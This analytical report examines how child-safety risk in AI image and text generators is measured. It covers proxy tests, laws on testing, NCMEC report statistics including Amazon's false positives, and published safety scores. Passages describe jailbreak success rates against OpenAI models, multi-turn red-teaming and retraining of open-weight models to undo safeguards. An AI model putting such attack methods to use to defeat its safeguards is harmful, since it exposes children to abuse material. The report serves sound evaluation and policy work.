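Removing a concept completely from the training data can stop ordinary prompts from producing it. Creţu and colleagues simulated this by asking a model for a Pokémon character created after the model was trained. Neither the character's name nor any of 20 descriptions produced a picture of it. This protection fails if someone can retrain the model, as anyone can with open weights. Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier model whose developers filtered people out of the training data and then couldn't get it to generate any, but few customers would want an image generator that can't depict people.

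All of this evidence depends on glasses being a reasonable stand-in for CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their images show faces and mostly clothed people, whereas CSAM may not show a face at all. They expect the results to carry over but can't confirm it, because the only direct check would be to generate CSAM. Failing a proxy test is therefore a good reason to worry about a model, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Tests also can't cover every possible prompt.

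### Would existing methods be enough?

Kale and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that child safety requires developers to apply existing methods more strictly and consistently, rather than develop new ones. Clean data, content filters, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are also the main defences against disinformation and extremist content. On this view, calling for new research could even give companies an excuse to delay basic work.

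Anthropic could have set up hash matching for its training data sooner, and Mistral could have assessed its older models, without a scientific breakthrough. Existing methods could probably prevent a good deal of misuse on services that developers run themselves, where they can filter requests, check outputs and ban accounts.

Kale and colleagues reply that the legal restrictions prevent developers from using some of these methods properly. They are right about testing, since a company can't apply adversarial testing "consistently" to CSAM if direct tests are illegal. Better use of today's filters also doesn't solve the problem of models that people can download and modify. But these are reasons to do new research alongside the basics, and a developer that hasn't done the basics can't blame the law.

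Another objection is that governments could remove much of the need for new methods by changing the law to let vetted testers generate CSAM under strict controls, since those testers could then use ordinary red teaming. This wouldn't protect the testers from trauma or stop offenders from modifying open-weight models, but it would directly measure whether a model will produce CSAM, which no proxy can do.

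### Testing through police or hotlines

Since American police may lawfully generate CSAM, a developer could in principle give a police unit access to an unreleased model. If the police had the money and expertise to test it, they could report how often it produced CSAM without sharing any images.

Hotlines can help a company test a classifier on abuse material the hotlines already hold, but they can't help it test an image generator, because that would mean making new abuse images.

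Working through partners is also slow. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from organisations authorised to store and review CSAM, which limits how quickly they can improve their detection models. A frontier developer that changes its safeguards every week might get test results for a version it has already replaced.

Even occasional police tests would be valuable, though. If a police unit ran a proxy test and a direct test on the same few models, researchers could see how well the proxy predicts the direct test's result. Other developers could then use the proxy with more confidence.

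### The UK's authorised testers

Developers in Britain had faced much the same legal problem as those in America, and in November 2025 the British government announced a more ambitious solution. According to its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that these testers would check, before a model is released, whether it can generate CSAM.

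Parliament has since passed the legislation as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in May, calls the new protection the "Technology Testing Defence". It lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to test, but doesn't automatically allow anyone to do so. The factsheet doesn't name any permitted organisations, and it is unclear whether ministers had used the power by December 2026.

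In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the new image-generator offence as not in force. The offence includes a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester might be able to use this defence, but would have to prove it after being charged. Few companies would ask their staff to take that risk, so permission in advance is much more useful.

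The scheme could make Britain the only country where a charity or developer can lawfully measure directly whether a model makes CSAM. It would presumably not protect anyone from American law. A British tester could send a company in California a failure rate and a description of the weakness, but sending the images would put the company's staff at legal risk.

The main weakness of the UK's testing provision is that developers don't have to use it. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* goes further and calls for independent auditing before and after launch, with standards set by governments. Without a mandatory duty, probably only careful developers will use the provision.

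### Proposals for an American safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher who co-wrote the interview study, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that responsibly test whether their models will produce CSAM. She told Mithani that this would be the most effective step the federal government could take. No such law appears to have passed by December 2026.

The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It set a precedent in 2022, when it said it wouldn't charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw either a comfort letter or an executive order. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

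States can offer less protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges. The state-level safe harbour that OpenAI has proposed would have the same problem even if all 50 states adopted it.

Offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the exception harder to abuse, but it would exclude independent researchers whom the company hasn't invited. The companies with the most to hide could then refuse all outside testing of their models. A better version would also cover outside institutions approved by the government, as the British scheme can.

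Another obstacle is political, as Pfefferkorn has heard the objection in Congress that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when they ought to be punished. According to Newser, she renewed her call after the scandal over sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok and also asked for immediate hearings. In Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blogger agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. That is a fair criticism of relying on a safe harbour alone, because permission to test doesn't give an unwilling company a reason to do it.

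Congress has made more progress on the easier problem of training data. A 2025 bill from Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, would encourage companies to screen their datasets and to remove and report explicit images of children. Companies that followed voluntary guidelines in good faith would get some legal protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. That protection would not cover testing what their models produce. The bill had advanced in committee by June 2026 but still needed a floor vote, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th)*.

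Legislators are sometimes willing to protect companies that handle CSAM. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* describes a bill that would shield approved cloud companies from liability when they store the material as evidence under contract to police and prosecutors. The bill passed one chamber in May 2026. But it is harder to persuade Congress to let a developer create new abuse images while testing its own product.

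## What do the counts of reported material show?

American developers can't freely test whether their models produce CSAM, so people often judge the problem by the number of reports companies file. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 increase is weak evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery, because Amazon filed most of that year's reports after scanning its training data. Amazon says that none of the material was AI-generated, and nearly all of the reports were false alarms.

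### Amazon's million reports

Amazon collects images and videos from the public web to train its AI models. As a signatory of the Safety by Design principles, it compares what it collects with a database of known abuse images. On its transparency page, Amazon says it scanned billions of items and flagged 1,098,047 of them in 2025. It removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed that 4,376 were CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

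The scan's precision was therefore 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047, or about 0.4%. For every item that was CSAM, Amazon reported about 250 that weren't.

That is very low for hash matching, which is meant to recognise only files that analysts have already confirmed. It is low because matches can be approximate. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so an offender can defeat it by resizing a picture. Companies therefore also use hashes that are similar for pictures that look similar, and they set a limit on how much two hashes can differ and still match.

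Suppose each hash is a row of 64 ones and zeros. A company that accepts up to four differences between two hashes will catch a copy saved at lower quality. If it accepts 20, it will also catch heavily edited copies, but it will match unrelated pictures with a similar pattern of light and dark. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), as reprinted in The Star.

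The size of the scan made this much worse. If Amazon scanned two billion items, about the lowest number that "billions" allows, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800. But confirmed CSAM was much rarer, at about two items in every million, so false alarms far outnumbered real finds.

A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data because a developer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless one, while keeping an abuse image could do real harm. Reporting is different because each false alarm takes up the time of people looking for children in danger. Amazon could have removed everything it flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed. It already had human reviewers check matches in Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service.

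Amazon's businesses together filed 1,120,171 reports in 2025, but after the corrections the company counts only 26,500 as confirmed CSAM. The total fell by nearly 98% although the amount of abuse did not change.

### How the reports became a flood of AI images

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first half of the year. The article, reprinted in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), attributed 380,000 of these to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI. Other outlets repeated the story, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*.

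In September, NCMEC published its own figure for the same six months, 440,419 reports, up from 6,835 a year earlier (*Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”*, 2025). NCMEC described these more carefully, as reports of generative AI "related to" child sexual exploitation. But it didn't say that most came from Amazon, that such a report might not involve a generated image, or why its figure was lower than the one in the press.

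Bloomberg published the explanation on 29 January 2026. Amazon said that its reports came from matches with a database of known material involving real victims, and that none involved AI-generated images. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, said Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online. NCMEC therefore couldn't trace it or try to get it removed, and police had nothing to investigate. McNulty criticised Amazon openly even though the company helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

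In its defence, Amazon said that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its more useful ones.

NCMEC says it learned only in January 2026 that many of the reports were false positives. Both accounts could be true, because NCMEC could have been warned that the reports would lack detail without being told that most of them would be wrong. NCMEC also says Amazon didn't send the files or their hashes, so it couldn't have discovered the errors by looking at the images.

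Amazon's claim that it had no useful information now looks weaker, because by April it had found web addresses for some of the confirmed material and given them to NCMEC. NCMEC can use them to ask the websites to take the images down, which took an average of 2.6 days in 2025. Instead, 4,376 real finds sat among more than a million false ones, some of them probably for a year or more.

### One checkbox for everything

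Companies report to NCMEC through a form with a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user generated an abuse image, asked for one in a text prompt or uploaded a real abuse photograph to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it because it had found suspected material in training data.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn argued that this form made the misunderstanding almost inevitable. NCMEC staff had told her and a colleague in February 2025 that companies meant different things by the checkbox. A company can explain what it meant in a text box, but it may not do so when it files hundreds of thousands of automated reports. She calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

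The sponsors of a Senate bill to keep CSAM out of AI models repeated the misunderstanding when they cited the New York Times story as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. Most of the reports behind that story came from a company that was already screening its training data, which is much of what such a bill is meant to encourage.

Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon as well as NCMEC. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in 2025. She asked why neither organisation had explained this sooner, when a few sentences from Amazon would have been enough.

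NCMEC replied within a day that it had begun a multi-year modernisation of its reporting system, which would allow more detailed reports. But US law lets companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even with a better form, the detail in reports would depend on what companies chose to enter. NCMEC added that Amazon had chosen to include minimal data in its reports.

That is a fair defence of NCMEC over the missing files and web addresses, but a less convincing one over the checkbox. Amazon's system could have ticked a box marked "found in training data" as easily as one marked "Generative AI", and the public would then have known in July 2025 what most of the reports were about.

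### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) sorts the reports into categories. Only one category clearly consists of reports about people who made or had AI-generated CSAM.

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 | Does it mean someone had generated CSAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | No |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 | Not necessarily |
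| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 | Not necessarily, since the attempt may have failed |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a written prompt | Over 145,000 | Unclear |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | Over 3,000 | Not necessarily |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

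The "generating or possessing" category makes up about 0.5% of the total. The listed categories add up to only about 1.43 million, and NCMEC doesn't account for the rest.

NCMEC's annual report gives a larger figure of more than 182,000 reports involving offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, so four-fifths of it depends on what the largest category means. NCMEC's March article describes people using AI to "alter or manipulate" abuse files, while its page about generative AI uses the phrase "engage or alter". The second wording could include someone who uploads an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot and gets no new image back. That person has still committed a serious crime, but hasn't necessarily generated anything.

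Any paper that presents 485,000, 440,419 or 1.5 million as a number of AI-generated images is therefore wrong. Subtracting Amazon's reports helps, but the remainder is still a count of reports. In November 2026, the research institute Childlight gave a figure of more than 400,000 for 2025 based on NCMEC's data, roughly the total without Amazon. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) rightly adds that these reports do not represent unique images or victims, and that many do not establish what role AI played.

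NCMEC's March breakdown included more than 330,000 AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon, about five times the total for all of 2024. Many may have involved no generated image, but the volume was not small. Pfefferkorn may therefore have overcorrected in January, when she concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. She relied partly on McNulty's statement to Bloomberg that other companies' AI-related reports had arrived in "really, really small volumes".

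The IWF's analysts, who assess each item themselves, also found far more AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is real, but NCMEC's totals can't show how large it is.

By June, NCMEC had been counting reports with a "generative AI nexus", its term for a report's connection to AI, for three years. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, still had to ask for basic details about the count. In a letter to NCMEC, Ossoff (2026) asked it to define the term and to give separate yearly counts for reports involving chatbots and reports involving AI-generated CSAM.

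### Generated images that companies didn't label

Amazon ticked the AI box for material that wasn't AI-generated, while other companies left AI-generated material unlabelled. NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, about one for every 14 that NCMEC identified. Part of the gap may be because NCMEC didn't add the AI box to its form until October 2023.

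Companies marked over a million reports as related to AI but only 11,000 files as generated by it, probably because Amazon's reports came without any files to label.

Even the count of 158,000 is incomplete. Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025, many of them duplicates, and its staff labelled only 14.6 million. The staff may also mistake a convincing fake for a photograph.

Companies have some good reasons for leaving the box empty. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), Pfefferkorn describes what she and a colleague heard in interviews. Companies send many reports automatically, without anyone looking at the file. When someone does look, deciding whether the image is synthetic means studying it for longer, and moderators said AI-generated material was often especially violent. A moderator could also mislabel a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, and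 the police may then put the case aside.

The STOP CSAM Act, a Senate bill, would require companies to indicate whether reported material was made or altered with AI or other software, if that information is reasonably available. A company that knowingly left this out could face a penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. Pfefferkorn objects that the wording is broad enough to cover a real photograph that someone had merely brightened. Companies worried about fines would probably tick the box more often, which would make the label even less informative. She is right about the wording, but a rule limited to generative AI would still be useful, particularly if companies could answer "not sure".

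### Senator Grassley's inquiry

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC on 2 March 2026 about companies that sent poor reports. He repeated the figure of 440,419 in a passage about predators who use AI to alter innocent pictures of children, although he cited Bloomberg's investigation later in the letter (Grassley, 2026).

After NCMEC replied, Grassley opened an inquiry in April into Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Grindr, Roblox, Amazon's AI division and xAI, which together had filed 81% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026) sets out NCMEC's complaints. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports was actionable. More than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports were unactionable at first because they contained too little information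 about users.

NCMEC also named some smaller companies. Invoke, another signatory of the Safety by Design principles, had filed 2,838 reports, none with usable location information.

The inquiry covered both too much reporting and too little. NCMEC accused TikTok of routinely sending material that had nothing to do with child exploitation, while Grindr included location information in only 4% of its reports. The Washington Times (2026) points out that false positives waste investigators' time, while missing a real case hurts victims. A company can cause both problems at once, as Amazon did when its other reports obscured a few thousand genuine finds.

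In its reply of 22 April, Amazon (2026) gave the results of its human review and said it had retracted the false positives and added filters that substantially reduced them.

Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's account, saying it had made more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. It also said that one of the problems was a coding error at NCMEC, which had sent low-priority reports straight to specialist police units. Fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching those units by about 45%.

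By August, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has a person confirm each match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its web address in the report. xAI adds the prompt when a report involves image generation, which gives investigators evidence of what the user was trying to make.

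These changes are useful, and public pressure from a senior senator probably helped. But the committee gives Grassley too much credit in places. It lists xAI's resubmission of old reports among the results of his inquiry, although it had announced in April that xAI had already resubmitted them after NCMEC complained to X Corp., a related company. NCMEC also noticed improvements at Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, and Bloomberg's investigation may explain some of Amazon's. The committee's August summary lists new procedures but doesn't give the share of reports that police can now act on.

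Amazon's change will also distort the next year-to-year comparison. If the company reports only confirmed material, NCMEC's AI-related total for 2026 could be far below 1.5 million. Someone who doesn't know about the change might conclude that AI-related abuse had fallen sharply.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

OpenAI's figures have none of Amazon's obvious problems, but they are still hard to interpret. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports between January and June 2025. In the same months of 2026 it filed 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, an increase of 69%.

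The 69% increase may mean that more people tried to misuse OpenAI's products, though the rate of misuse would be unchanged if the number of users grew by the same percentage. OpenAI may instead have become better at detecting abuse or begun checking more of what users upload. Its counting rules also affect the total, because it may file several reports about one user or image, and it counts follow-up reports about serious cases as additional reports.

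The totals don't measure how often OpenAI's models generated CSAM either, because the company reports abuse material and child endangerment found anywhere on its platforms, including real photographs that users upload. NCMEC put just over 7,000 reports from all companies in the "generating or possessing" category for 2025. OpenAI filed more than ten times as many reports in half of that year, so the great majority of them must have been about something else.

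NCMEC warns against treating the companies that report most as the worst offenders. John Shehan, who oversees its work on child exploitation, told the New York Times that these companies are usually more proactive in looking for abuse. Meta makes the same argument about its own reports, which numbered nearly 11 million in 2025. The argument is sound, though it also serves Meta's interests. Meta also says that grouping copies of viral images into single reports contributed significantly to a fall in its total in 2024. A company can therefore change its count considerably without any change in how people behave.

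A low count can be just as misleading. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had not reported any CSAM from its training data, but it didn't say how much it had scanned, and it was still setting up hash matching in the year to April 2025. Zero reports would be reassuring if the company had scanned billions of images with a good tool.

Reports vary in how much material they contain. OpenAI's reports contain about one piece of content each on average, while the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 491 reports, or about 16 per report. Many files that companies send to NCMEC are duplicates. In 2025, only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos they sent were unique.

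The most useful addition would be a denominator, the total that a count should be divided by. The IWF publishes one. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that, of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, 4,586 were identified as AI-generated, or about 1%. For videos, the figure was 3,443 out of 63,682, or about 5%. These percentages describe only what IWF analysts found, but they show that AI-generated material was still a small share of those findings, and a larger share of the videos than of the images.

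AI companies would need different denominators for different kinds of report:

- For training data, the number of files scanned, along with how many matches a person confirmed.
- For uploads, the number of files that users uploaded and the company checked.
- For attempts to generate CSAM, the number of generation requests, and how many attempts succeeded.
- For offenders, the number of active accounts, with each reported account counted once.

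If OpenAI had published these figures for both periods, readers could tell whether misuse had grown faster than use of its products. They would still need to know how much abuse its detection missed, because a company that switched off half its filters would report a lower rate of misuse. To estimate the missed abuse, a company would also have to check a random sample of the content its filters had passed.

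## What do developers publish about their child-safety tests?

Test results are a better guide than report counts to how often a company's models produce abusive content. Developers that publish these results usually do so in model cards and system cards. Most of the cards for leading image and video generators report no tests concerning children. OpenAI publishes some scores, but they cover less than a reader might assume.

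### An audit of 14 image and video generators

Kale and colleagues chose 14 widely used generators from popular leaderboards for image and video generation. They checked by hand whether each had a public card and whether that card reported any evaluation that dealt with children, explicit sexual content in general, or CSAM.

| What the card reported | Products |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on children, explicit content and CSAM | Sora, Sora 2 |
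| An evaluation on explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| None of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No public card | Runway Gen-4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Only the cards for Sora and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generators, had dedicated sections on child safety and CSAM. Five products had no card, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, despite their popularity.

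Kale and colleagues warn against assuming that a safeguard doesn't exist because it isn't documented. Google, for example, told Thorn about large-scale adversarial testing in 2024, but its later cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluation in any of the three categories. By its own account, then, Google tests much more than those two cards show.

The companies that did well in the audit also benefited from a lenient standard. A card counts if it reports any relevant evaluation, whether in a single sentence or a detailed table, and whether the result is good or bad.

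The most worrying entries are probably FLUX.1, Janus, SDXL and Z-Image, because people can download versions of all four and run them without filters. None of the four cards reported a test that would help a hosting site or an app maker judge the risk. The omission is somewhat more excusable for SDXL, because Stability AI released it in 2023, before signing the Safety by Design principles.

Kale and colleagues acknowledge a case against publishing such results. The same results that help a careful app maker find a well-protected model could help an offender find a vulnerable one. That is a real risk for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The risk seems smaller for hosted models, because a single overall score doesn't reveal which requests got through, and the developer can fix the model after publishing the score. Filling in a card may also prompt the developer's staff to check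 their safeguards before release.

At least one of the companies without a card, Runway, has since published an account of its testing. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway tests its models across text, image, video and audio "to the extent legally permissible" before release. Runway also uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving children or adults out of its training data. That addresses concept fusion, which several larger companies didn't mention when they answered Thorn. But the page gives no scores or test sizes, and its only figure about abuse is the 516 reports Runway sent to NCMEC in 2025.

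OpenAI has released a newer image generator than DALL-E 3, with a system card. That card would hardly do better on child safety by the audit's criteria, because OpenAI reports a single set of results for all kinds of harmful images.

### What OpenAI's text score measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for two models that the company put into ChatGPT in August, gives the clearest published scores. In the "Sexual/minors" category, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.922 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.966.

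OpenAI's "not_unsafe" metric is the share of test cases in which the model's output did not break the company's relevant policy. A score of 0.922 means that the output broke the policy in about 8% of cases.

A model passes if it refuses or answers in some harmless way, for example by turning the conversation away from the abusive request, so the metric isn't quite a refusal rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renames it the "safe completion rate", which also covers actions the model takes.

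A failure isn't necessarily CSAM, because the category tests text and OpenAI's policies forbid much that falls outside the legal definition of CSAM, such as sexual roleplay involving a child. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who try to get its models to write stories in which children are abused. A suggestive passage in such a story and practical advice for an abuser could each count as one failure, though the advice is far more dangerous.

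OpenAI took the prompts from real conversations and deliberately built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It says that the error rates don't represent average use, so the 8% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT gets 8% of these requests wrong. OpenAI also tested the model alone, without the filters used in ChatGPT, and at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users get.

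OpenAI ran the same test on earlier ChatGPT models:

| Model | Sexual/minors score | Disallowed outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.872 | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 | 171 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.922 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.966 | 34 |

OpenAI compares Sol with the June update it replaced and finds no statistically significant difference. That comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out the May update, which failed about one time in 110, while Sol failed about one time in 13. OpenAI doesn't explain why the score rose so sharply in May or why it fell again.

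Some of this movement may be chance. Readers can't tell how much because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, although doing so would reveal nothing useful to offenders. If the category had 200 prompts, a score of 0.922 would have a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. With 2,000 prompts, the margin would be just over one point.

Grading can also go wrong. OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content and reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that requests to translate hateful text had caused it. Those translations didn't break OpenAI's policies, so they shouldn't have lowered the score. OpenAI deserves credit for checking and disclosing this. If a grader instead passed a harmful answer, the error would be harder to notice because it would improve the score.

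An improved test score can be misleading even when the grading is accurate. Kale and colleagues cite research finding that safety benchmark scores may reflect a model's general capability more than its safety. A more capable model might score higher because it recognizes disguised requests, but it might also be more useful to an offender when it fails.

### Tests for teenage users are a separate matter

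The August card was also OpenAI's first to include dedicated tests for users under 18. Sol scored 0.971 for sexual content in those tests, which measure whether ChatGPT behaves suitably when a teenager is using it. Its lower score of 0.922 for "Sexual/minors" concerns content that sexualises children, whoever asks for it.

### Why 99% can still mean many failures

On a very large service, a score close to 1 can still mean a large number of failures. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a service has a billion users who each send ten requests a week. One request in 100,000 is an attempt to get sexual content about children. The company's filters stop 90% of the disallowed replies that the model produces.

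| In one hypothetical week | Model scoring 0.92 | Model scoring 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Attempts to get sexual content about children | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disallowed replies from the model | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Disallowed replies that reach a user | 800 | 100 |

Even the better model would produce about 5,200 disallowed replies a year. Users who keep trying would get a disproportionate share. At least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 57% of the time with the first model and about 10% of the time with the second.

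The failure rate in ordinary use could be lower than the test results, since most abusive requests are probably cruder than the ones OpenAI chose for its test, or higher, since determined offenders adapt. Readers need this rate, and OpenAI has gone some way towards providing it. In the GPT-5.5 card, it also estimates how often disallowed content appears in a sample that resembles real traffic, using conversations stripped of identifying details. A similar estimate for sexual content about children, published with the number of conversations sampled, would be more useful than a more precise score on the hard test.

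### Attempts to defeat the model

OpenAI's "Sexual/minors" prompts come from hard conversations, but many offenders use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. A model can do well on hard prompts and still do badly on jailbreaks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely between tests. In the August test, it stayed within policy on about 96% of the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing. When OpenAI later tested it on jailbreaks about violence, it refused only 22% of the moderate ones and 48% of the severe ones. These results are only loosely comparable because the prompts were different, the version of the model may have been too, and OpenAI had designed the jailbreaks to beat its earlier models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to be more robust, refused 95% of the moderate jailbreaks and 98% of the severe ones.

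That jailbreak test covers biological weapons, violence and cyberattacks, but includes no results for child sexual exploitation. So readers can see how much GPT-6 Astra improved at resisting jailbreaks about violence, but can't tell whether that improvement extends to child sexual exploitation. The models in this test answer in text, so the ban on generating CSAM doesn't explain the omission. The psychological burden on staff may be part of the reason, although other AI models wrote the jailbreaks.

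Another OpenAI test uses a standard that suits child safety well. An attacker can hold a long conversation with the model and change tactics after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Because an offender needs to succeed only once, this kind of result is a better measure of the protection a model offers than an average over single prompts.

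A model that refused every request would pass every safety test, so OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. It notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's good jailbreak results may reflect a general tendency to refuse. A chatbot that won't discuss child sexual abuse at all can't help a parent who has found threatening messages on a child's phone, or a survivor who wants to know where to report abuse.

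### A test of the whole image product

OpenAI tested its image generator together with its filters. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes two main layers of filters. The first checks the request, and the second checks any uploaded pictures and then the finished image before the user sees it.

The testers wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden images. A model graded each result ten times, and the consensus of those grades determined whether the result broke the rules. OpenAI tested the product's standard mode and its "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request first. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters accurately.

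| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the filters | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe results overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

This is more informative than a single score because it separates what the model does from what the filters do. The two modes have almost the same result in the bottom row, but for different reasons. In standard mode, the model often draws the forbidden image, and the filters nearly always stop it. In thinking mode, the model tends to turn the request into something harmless, but the filters miss one in eight of the forbidden images it still draws.

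The difference would matter if offenders found a way around the model's reasoning. Suppose they could make thinking mode produce forbidden images as often as standard mode does, 22% of the time, and the filters still missed 12.5% of them. About 2.8% of all attempts would then get through, more than three times as many as in OpenAI's test, and readers could not work this out from the overall figure of 99.2% alone.

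The figures also depend on the grader. If it wrongly labels an abusive picture as harmless, that picture counts as safe whether or not the filters caught it. Like the grader, the filters rely on an AI model, so both may miss some of the same images. Having people check a set of results would help, though abuse images would have to be checked at an organisation that may lawfully view them.

For child safety, the bigger problem is that OpenAI combined all its categories, from violence to sexual content, into one figure. Suppose 100 of the 3,112 prompts concerned children. The overall figure would be 99.1% whether the product handled all 100 safely or all 27 missed images came from them. In the second case, more than a quarter of the prompts about children would have produced a forbidden image that got past the filters.

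OpenAI says it runs several further sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors". It doesn't give the results or explain how it runs these evaluations without generating illegal images. It may have good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but it could publish the number of tests and the share that failed.

Another gap is in testing how models handle pictures that users upload. OpenAI has reported that some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it. In the August card, the tests that combine pictures and text cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but have no category for children, partly because the law limits holding abuse images. OpenAI relies on hash matching and Thorn's classifier to catch such uploads, but it doesn't report in the card how well those tools work inside ChatGPT, which would be the most relevant evidence.

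### What is known about the other large developers

OpenAI's cards don't show what the rest of the industry does. For Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, the best evidence is still what they told Thorn about the year to April 2025, and none of them gave Thorn a failure rate. Amazon and Microsoft only sent links to existing reports, and xAI had no public card for Grok Imagine at the time of the audit.

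Some of these companies may have published more since. Anthropic and Google, at least, reported doing substantial testing, so they could start improving their disclosure by publishing results they presumably already have. Anthropic wasn't in the audit, which covered only image and video generators. Its main risk is in text, where it could produce a score like OpenAI's without the legal problem of generating images.

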